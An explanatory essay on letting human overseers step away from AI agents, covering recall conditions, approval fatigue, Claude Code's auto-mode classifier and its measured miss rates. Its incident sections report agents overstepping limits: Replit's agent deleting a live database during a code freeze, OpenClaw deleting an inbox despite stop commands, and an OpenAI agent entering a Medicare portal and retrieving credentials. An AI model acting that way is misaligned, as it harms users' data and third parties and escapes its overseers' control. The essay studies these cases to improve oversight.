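# Intermittent human oversight of AI: letting the overseer leave during low-risk phases

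## What it means for an overseer to step away

A developer can give an AI agent a task in the evening, go to bed and read the result in the morning. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, edit files and send messages without a person carrying out each step. *We Let AI Agents Rewrite a 92M-Message-a-Day Service* describes how engineers at Checkly, a website-monitoring company, worked this way on one of its central programs. They first wrote automatic tests that defined correct behaviour, then told an agent to write a new version of the program that would pass them. The agent ran overnight and produced about 13,000 lines of code. The engineers reviewed the code and sent their own company's traffic through it, and retries failed almost at once. They had based the tests on three queues for retried jobs, but the production system has up to 18 in each region. The code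 rested on the same wrong assumption, so no test could have raised an alarm during the night.

In intermittent human oversight, a person stops watching an automated system during a phase that someone has judged low risk, and comes back when the phase ends or something goes wrong. The *overseer* is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the system's failures. The *absence phase* is the time when the overseer is not watching. An *entry condition* is what must be true before the overseer may leave, for instance that the agent can reach only test data. A *recall condition* is an event or reading that is supposed to bring the overseer back, such as a failed test or an attempt to use a stored password. People have used or tried the same arrangement on ships, in aircraft and in cars. In each case, we can ask who decides that the phase is low risk, what calls the overseer back, how long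 they need to understand the situation, and what they then catch or miss.

### Other ways to oversee

Intermittent oversight lets the overseer leave while the system works, and a signal can bring them back before the work is complete. In continuous watching, the overseer follows the system throughout and can step in at any moment. In step-by-step approval, the system stops before each action until a person agrees. Someone who reviews only the finished result is also free to leave, but they see nothing until the work is complete, and no signal can bring them in earlier.

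*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares approval to a gate, which a process cannot pass without the human, and oversight to a switch, which lets the human redirect a process that runs by default. It defines an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene and is in a position to do so. A person who is asleep would have difficulty meeting that standard.

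Much then depends on whether the person can still act before the work takes effect. If no work is released until a reviewer has seen it, Baum and Laux count even a daily review as real-time oversight with a delay. A review after the work has taken effect can only change what the system does next time. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, has agents work on his code five times a day, but he merges every change himself, so a faulty change made at night stays in a queue until he acts on it. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents built 11 features in 14.6 hours. A managing agent approved each plan, two other models reviewed the change, and the managing agent merged it and started the next without waiting for human approval.

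The overseer's main work may therefore come before stepping away. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that a person who delegates to an agent should first write down the rules, values and constraints it must work within and the conditions under which it must hand back control. Afterwards, the person reads the record and revises the rules. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing only monthly totals would miss most of what she cares about.

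### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

People miss more rare signals the longer they watch, an effect known as the *vigilance decrement*, and people who must approve one action after another tend to stop reading what they approve. Agents also produce more than anyone can follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility.

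Most of what agents do is also fairly harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible. That figure supports focusing human attention on a small part of the work. It is weaker support for letting the overseer leave, because a model classified each action in isolation, and a series of reversible actions can have an irreversible result. A long overnight run may also include several irreversible actions.

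*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contains the strongest arguments both for and against letting an overseer step away. Mitchell and colleagues regard expert attention as scarce and fatigue as inevitable, so they recommend enforced breaks, task rotation and shifts. But they also argue that people who hand work to automation lose the knowledge they need to step in. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more the machine does, the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when it fails. The operator loses *situation awareness*, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Mitchell and colleagues add that checking only the outputs will not reliably make up for this loss, because some errors leave no trace there.

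These two positions conflict less than they seem to. In a shift system, one person watches while another rests, but an absence phase leaves nobody watching. Evidence that rest helps a tired observer therefore does not by itself show that a system can do without an observer. To justify an absence phase, one must show that the phase is safe or that the overseer can be recalled when needed.

A returning overseer also needs *context recovery*, which means regaining enough understanding of what has happened to judge what the system is doing now. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) describes coming back to agents' work after two or three days without remembering every half-finished branch or why he had chosen one direction over another. He relies on short task summaries and detailed handoff notes to resume work. He can spend all morning on them, but an overseer called back to deal with a failure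 doesn't have that long.

### The time budget

The *time budget* is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and harm that cannot be undone. Recall works only if everything that has to happen fits inside it:

*B* > *D* + *A* + *R* + *C* + *X*

Here *B* is the time budget, *D* the time to detect the trouble, *A* the time to alert the overseer, *R* the time they take to return, *C* the time they need to recover context, and *X* the time to decide and act. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise argues that a human in the loop provides no meaningful control if they arrive after the change that mattered.

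Suppose an agent is cleaning up a shop's test database at night and finds the address of the live database in a settings file. At 02:10 it connects to the live database, which is the first detectable sign of trouble. It spends 12 minutes copying the customer table, then at 02:22 begins to delete records that exist nowhere else. An overseer who has stepped away therefore has 12 minutes from the first sign to return and stop the agent before the deletions begin.

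| Step (invented figures, in minutes) | Developer asleep | Developer at a desk nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the connection (*D*) | 1 | 1 |
| Alert the developer (*A*) | 1 | 1 |
| Return to the screen (*R*) | 6 | 1 |
| Recover context (*C*) | 10 | 4 |
| Decide and act (*X*) | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |
| Time budget (*B*) | 12 | 12 |

The developer at the desk stops the deletion with four minutes to spare, and the sleeping one arrives eight minutes late. A better alarm would not get the sleeping developer there in time. Even if detection and alert were instant, the response would take 18 minutes, nearly all of it spent waking up, walking to the computer and working out what the agent had been doing. *Sleep inertia*, the impaired thinking in the minutes after waking, makes those last steps slower and less reliable. Lengthening the budget would help more. If the system forced every deletion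 in a live database to wait half an hour, *B* would rise to 42 minutes and the sleeping developer would be in time.

The recall times that matter are those on a bad night, when the overseer's phone is on silent or the agent has been busy in four places at once. An average within the time budget is little comfort if a quarter of recalls exceed it. Some harms give no warning, which leaves no time for a recall. The only protection against those is to make the agent unable to cause them, so *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats restricted permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence.

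### What a pause changes

A *safe holding state* is a condition the system can put itself in and keep until a human arrives, such as a stopped car or a paused agent. It splits the inequality in two. With *H* for the time the system needs to reach the holding state, and *S* for the time it can stay there before the pause does damage of its own, the requirements become:

*B* > *D* + *H*

*S* > *A* + *R* + *C* + *X*

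Now only the automated steps have to finish before the original harm would occur. If the agent in the example stops within seconds of connecting to the live database, detection and pause together take little more than one of the 12 minutes. The developer's 19 minutes count against *S*, and an agent that has only opened a connection can wait until morning.

Whether a pause is safe depends on when it happens and what is going on elsewhere in the meantime. Suppose the agent stops halfway through a change that has locked the customer table, so the shop can't take orders, and the shop can tolerate this for at most 15 minutes. The first inequality holds, but the second fails.

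Designers of agent software already build on this idea. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review that pauses an action, shows the reviewer its context, records the decision and then resumes the action. The pause gives the reviewer time, and the displayed context helps them catch up faster. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding back only the action that needs a human while the agent continues with work that does not depend on it. Pauses then disrupt less work, so people have less reason to switch them off. However, the software must correctly identify which work is independent, because an error lets the agent continue with work affected by the problem under review.

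### Two errors at the boundary

An absence phase can go wrong if the overseer leaves when they should have stayed, or if the phase stops being low risk and no one calls them back in time (a *missed or late recall*).

An overseer can easily leave too early because the person who judges the risk usually wants to leave. The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that people adjust their oversight of AI to the perceived stakes, the time they have, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Their time and interest don't affect how dangerous the task is. One remedy is to define an *operating envelope* in advance, which is the set of conditions in which a system is approved to work without a human. The entry condition is then a check that the system is inside the envelope.

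Such a check should include the agent's recent record. Yan and colleagues asked whether earlier mistakes help to predict later ones, as they would if an agent misread a file and then built on the misreading. Their model gives each moment a baseline error rate and adds a contribution from every past error, which fades with time. They fitted it to logs of coding agents and tested it on 78 further sessions containing 52 errors, then ran a similar comparison on 950 runs of a benchmark. In both tests, the model predicted errors better when it included past errors than when it left them out. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and their error labels are provisional. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a judgement about an agent that has been making mistakes for the past hour, and to treat a cluster of small errors as a condition for recalling the overseer.

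Missed recalls often begin with a signal that means less than it appears to. In *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?*, Yuvanelis (2026) describes a nightly job that started coding agents and wrote him a report. One morning the report described a quiet night and then listed 12 pieces of finished work that had failed to upload. No agent had started, because a program file had moved the day before. The check for finished work gave the same answer every night regardless of what had happened, and he had seen its warning two nights earlier without questioning it. He had insisted on a report even for empty nights so that he would know the job had died if none came, but the job still sent a report when it failed to start any agents.

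Other harms build up without any single event that could trigger an alarm. Baum and colleagues imagine their correspondence agent declining one meeting after another until a student has lost all contact with her supervisor. Each refusal is reasonable, so a recall condition that checks actions one at a time will miss the harm. More sensitive recall conditions would interrupt the overseer more often, and *Agent-Native Applications* warns that frequent requests reduce the quality of a reviewer's attention. After several false alarms, an overseer may also stop responding.

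### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems, though it does not plainly say whether the overseer may leave. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use", with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Overseers must be able to "duly monitor" the system, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". The text does not require constant presence. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, reads it in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) as a requirement that a human be able to override the system, whether or not one is there. Baum and colleagues consider it compatible with rules and recall conditions set in advance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* is stricter about irreversible actions, holding that someone must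 be able to intervene in real time. The most natural reading is that an overseer may step away as long as they can still intervene before the harm. This is the time-budget condition again, and a sleeping overseer with no holding state to rely on would often fail it. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

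## Coding agents that run without step-by-step approval

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for software work. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file edit and every command. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Developers could instead run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach, but sandboxes take work to maintain, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. The alternative was a setting that removed the prompts without replacing them with another safeguard.

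In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in it on every plan. Some users now leave agents running overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of code changes for him to review.

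### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests unread after a long run of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show inattention, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3% of individual requests, but a plan offers far more to disagree with than a single command. The settings people choose are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

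Outside researchers find much the same. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their care in such answers. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to make prompts go away.

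*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Better code from the agents might explain some of that, but the approval rate rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

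Fatigue is only one reason approval prompts fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a well-rested user could have missed the danger.

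### What auto mode checks, and what it doesn't

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit files inside the project folder without a check, apart from a few protected files. The classifier checks nearly everything else before it runs, including most commands, requests to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Users can also write fixed rules, which Claude Code applies first. Some rules forbid an action, and others make the agent stop and ask, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains.

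The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a slower second stage, which reasons before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. By default it blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data to outsiders. A user can override all but the strictest blocks by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's configuration guide, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history unless the user names that step.

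In this arrangement, the user leaves when they like, and nobody decides that the next few hours will be low risk. The classifier judges the risk of one action at a time, though it can see the session's earlier commands and might recognise a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses harm that builds up over several permitted steps. It proposes an approval screen that shows how each new action relates to earlier ones and what they would do together, but this only helps if someone is there to read it.

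After a block, Claude Code shows a notification, and the agent looks for another way to do the task without waiting for the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The agent then waits for an answer, which is usually safe.

Some runs give the agent no way to ask a person for approval. In March, Anthropic described a design that ended such a run once it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so repeated blocks no longer end the absence phase in these runs.

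The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Before auto mode, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so bringing the overseer back depends more on the classifier. If the classifier approves a dangerous action, nothing calls the overseer back.

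### The August 2026 comparison

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Each tester saw one such command, so the study covers 1,053 decisions.

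The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Both blocked 137, and neither blocked 110. If a tester had checked every command in addition to auto mode, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue setting in within a session, though the people who got through 50 prompts may have approved commands more readily from the start.

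The gap between people and classifier is too large to dismiss, but either rate could be quite different in real work. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" without listing them or saying how many different ones it used. Repeating a few commands across a thousand trials would test the classifier much less thoroughly than using a thousand different ones. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had little of their own to lose. A developer who knows the project might notice more.

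People can do better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. They had only 18 actions to review, each described in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Most of the excessive actions were also milder than a dangerous command, so the two percentages measure slightly different skills. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the testers' failure came from the number and wording of the prompts.

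The test may have been easier for the classifier than real use, because a dangerous command inserted into a session probably stands out more than one the agent chooses while trying to help. Anthropic's tests in March 2026 included 52 actions that agents had chosen themselves, taken from sessions in which they had overstepped. An earlier version of the classifier missed about nine of these (17%). When it did, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and it blocked 0.4% of actions in 10,000 samples of ordinary use. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised people to review such changes themselves.

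Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, as the experiment did, but they have their own weakness. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some return to manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain serious harm more often even if the two methods were equally safe.

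The August article also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 such attempts, and none succeeded against Anthropic's newer models in auto mode. With no permission checks, 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average, so there were almost no successful attacks left for the classifier to stop. Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that constant approval prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

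### Tests by outside researchers

All of those figures come from the company that sells Claude Code. Independent tests, on tasks chosen to be difficult, have produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded those limits. Of all the changes the agent made, 36.8% were of a kind that auto mode doesn't check. Even among the 160 actions that its classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

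Other developers now offer similar modes. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks and on a set of prompt injection tests. The checker in Codex sees some of the agent's tool output and can look up information itself, while the other two see only requests and actions. All three let through most of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, and none blocked those actions at a significantly different rate from legitimate ones.

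This was largely because the requests did not state their limits. A user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A careful human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating its limits, and submitted the same actions again.

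| Product | Excessive actions approved in the original run | Approved on resubmission, request unchanged | Approved on resubmission, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% of 84 | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 80% | 20% |

The table doesn't rank the products fairly, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. The improvement within each row is more informative. Wrongful blocks also fell. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an excessive action in 384 runs. Stronger checking models did not help consistently. In Codex, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 with a stronger model.

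Spending a few minutes writing down an agent's limits before leaving it alone may therefore help more than a better classifier. But the sentences Yang and colleagues added were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user will forget things. A limit stated in conversation can also disappear during a long run, when the software condenses earlier messages to save space. For anything that must hold all night, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule instead.

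### Ten thousand actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions over several weeks and 5 of them are dangerous (both numbers are invented). A person who misses 86.4% of dangerous actions would let through about 4.3 of them on average, and a classifier that misses 11% would let through 0.55. Miss rates from other tests give very different results.

| Reviewer and test | Share missed | Expected to get through, of 5 |
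|---|---|---|
| People, August test | 86.4% | 4.32 |
| People after 50 or more prompts, August test | about 95% | 4.75 |
| Auto mode, August test | 11% | 0.55 |
| Auto mode, 52 real actions, March test | 17% | 0.85 |
| Claude Code on unclear requests, Yang and colleagues | 54% | 2.70 |
| Auto mode on unclear requests, Ji and colleagues | 81% | 4.05 |

The last two rows show what can happen when the user doesn't state the limits. Nobody gave people the same unclear requests, so the rows don't show whether auto mode is better than a person.

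An expected value of 0.55 can also seem safer than it is. If the classifier's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the five gets through is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. In practice, the five may stem from a single misunderstanding, such as the agent mistaking a live system for a test copy. A classifier that accepts the first would then probably accept the rest. The average also doesn't account for severity, and one deleted customer database can do more harm than many small errors.

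The comparison assumes that people give the agent the same amount of work with or without auto mode. At the August rates, a person lets through about eight times as many dangerous actions as the classifier, so auto mode would lose its advantage if it led people to run eight times as many actions of the same kind. There is no sign of an increase that large, though Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more sets of code changes. The larger concern is that people may begin to delegate riskier work because they trust the classifier.

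### Do experienced users oversee better?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, examines how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

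That is a plausible account of what they do, but it doesn't show that they do it well, because an interruption rate doesn't include the times people should have stepped in but didn't. Suppose a beginner's agent goes wrong in 6 turns out of 100 and an experienced user's in 20, because the experienced user sets harder tasks. Even if every interruption caught a real mistake, the beginner would catch 5 of 6 and the experienced user only 9 of 20.

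People often interrupt for reasons other than catching a bad action. In 32% of cases they were correcting the agent or supplying technical context, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Beginners can stop a bad action by refusing it at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. The Decoder also observed that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners, and even they leave about 91 turns in 100 alone. In *Habituation at the Gate*, code reviewers seemed to scrutinize code less as they gained experience. A test like the one in August, with results split by experience, would give a better answer than either study.

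The February figures also describe people who were mostly still at their desks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a person has to be watching an agent to interrupt it in that time. Only the longest 0.1% of turns were long enough to resemble an absence, and the cutoff for that group rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who leave an agent running overnight.

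Newer figures suggest that overseers are leaving for longer. Vorwerck reports in August 2026 that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, although much of that increase must come from removing the prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 puts average use at 20 hours a week. At that rate, many people will soon have the habits of the experienced group, whether or not those habits are good.

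### When the agent asks for a decision

A recall is useful only if the person who returns makes a good decision. One group in Yan's experiment had a setup much like auto mode after a pause. A model let 8 of the 18 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each request and approved 46.1% of the excessive actions. 43% let the assistant read private messages it didn't need.

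A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group outside the random draw, so the difference between groups is less certain than the approval rate itself. The result also qualifies the advice to write down limits before leaving, because a rule that forbids an action works while the overseer is away, but an "ask me" rule depends on how carefully they read the request when they return.

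Yan's participants had only a simulated day to keep in mind, but a developer returning to a coding agent may first have to reconstruct hours of work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% said they read through the agent's changes and 67.0% said they check its logs or reasoning. One practitioner they interviewed found it hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone. A pause gives the developer time for that reading, but Claude Code lets them approve without doing any of it.

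## Incidents with agents left running

In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, an agent did something seriously wrong without asking anyone first. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. In February 2026, an agent program called OpenClaw deleted the email of a researcher at Meta. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September.

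We can't tell from cases like these how often unattended runs go wrong. The Meta researcher's post about her inbox drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and few people would share a post about a run that went well. Many failures also stay private, and some go unnoticed. If, for illustration, ten failures became public out of a million unattended runs, the failure rate would be about 1 in 10,000 if one failure in ten becomes public, but about 1 in 100 if only one in a thousand does.

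The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, also includes two about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory in one case and an engineer's production database in the other. Agents were therefore still deleting data by accident well after the Replit case, but a list of reports can't show whether such accidents have become rarer.

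### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* explains that both the app and the data were on Replit. By the eighth day he was complaining of "rogue changes" and invented data, though Tom's Hardware reported that he was still positive about the agent's writing and its response to his ideas.

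Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, so the phase looked low risk. He had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it, which left the agent responsible for calling him back. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he returned to the project too late to stop the deletion and found the database erased. It had held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

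Lemkin had little reason to rely on another code freeze, because the agent had repeatedly ignored earlier ones. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he described getting up early the day before to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He and the agent rewrote the app's main pages that day, and then the agent deleted the database.

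The agent told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. The blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, returning the project to an earlier saved state, and got his data back. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin could have learned this before he started, but that doesn't explain why an agent under a freeze could still delete a live database.

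### OpenClaw and the Meta researcher's inbox

Summer Yue directs research at Meta on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and asked it to sort her overfull inbox. She had good reasons to think this was low risk. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue had told it to confirm before acting. She had also searched its instruction files beforehand and deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

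The agent was supposed to bring her back by asking for confirmation, but it never asked. On 23 February she posted that she had watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going, so she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there.

Yue thinks the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which condenses earlier messages, and that her instruction was lost as a result. This explanation is plausible but not certain. She also wrote that she might have missed one of the "be proactive" instructions and had not worked out that part.

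If she is right that the agent lost its instruction because it had too much to read, more weeks in the test inbox would probably not have helped. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* describes that inbox as a smaller "toy" one, so she had tested the agent's judgement on individual messages but not whether it would keep its instruction while reading a large inbox.

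The first visible sign was the deletion itself, so Yue had almost no time to save the first few messages. Intervening faster could only have reduced the total loss. If the agent deleted five messages a second and Yue needed a minute to reach the computer (both figures are invented), she would have lost 300 messages on the way. With a working stop button on her phone, pressed after five seconds, she would have lost 25.

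How much she lost is unclear. Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry, puts the loss at hundreds of messages. Goldman doesn't report whether she recovered any of them.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions that they are supposed to answer from public statistics. One question was about government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI gave it to an experimental internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The model had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

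Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the following dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 (eastern Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then gets into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
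| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises publicly | 102 |

The first detectable sign of trouble came before the breach, when the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that attempts to get past access controls there were unsuccessful. An alarm for repeated refusals by outside systems might have stopped the run at that point.

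A likely reason nobody stepped in is that there were far more runs than any staff could watch. OpenAI found the breach only by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The hour doesn't explain the inaction, since it was late morning on a Thursday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

OpenAI started that review because one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the Medicare breach.

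The warning to Services Australia was slow as well. OpenAI emailed it to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. By then the agent's run was long over, so the warning could only help the agency secure the portal and find out what the agent had taken.

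The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Some researchers questioned the word "hack". Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. A few days later, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that the model had run commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and written files. Poor configuration may have made access easier, but those actions went well beyond looking up a statistic.

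OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patient records. People can delete the files the agent wrote and change the credentials it retrieved, but they can't undo its reading of internal files.

### Four boundary errors

These incidents involve four different errors, and each calls for a different remedy.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to leave the live system alone, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. An enforced freeze would remove that access until a person restored it, so the agent could not harm the data even if it misunderstood or ignored the instruction.

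Yue's agent may have lost an instruction during a long run. This is harder to spot in advance than an unenforced limit, because the agent can follow the instruction perfectly until losing it. A second model that checks each action, as in Claude Code's auto mode, might have caught the deletions, but only if it still had her instruction or recognised the danger without it. Requiring confirmation in the mail software would have been safer, since compaction can't remove a rule stored outside the conversation.

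In the Medicare case, an agent with a harmless task reached a sensitive system. According to OpenAI, the agent was still looking for the original spending figures when it examined the portal's source code. A monitor that checked only whether the agent was working on its assigned task might therefore have found nothing wrong. An entry condition for such a run has to cover what the agent can reach as well as its assigned task. OpenAI has since followed this approach by adding network restrictions, expanding its monitoring and introducing controls to block live internet access.

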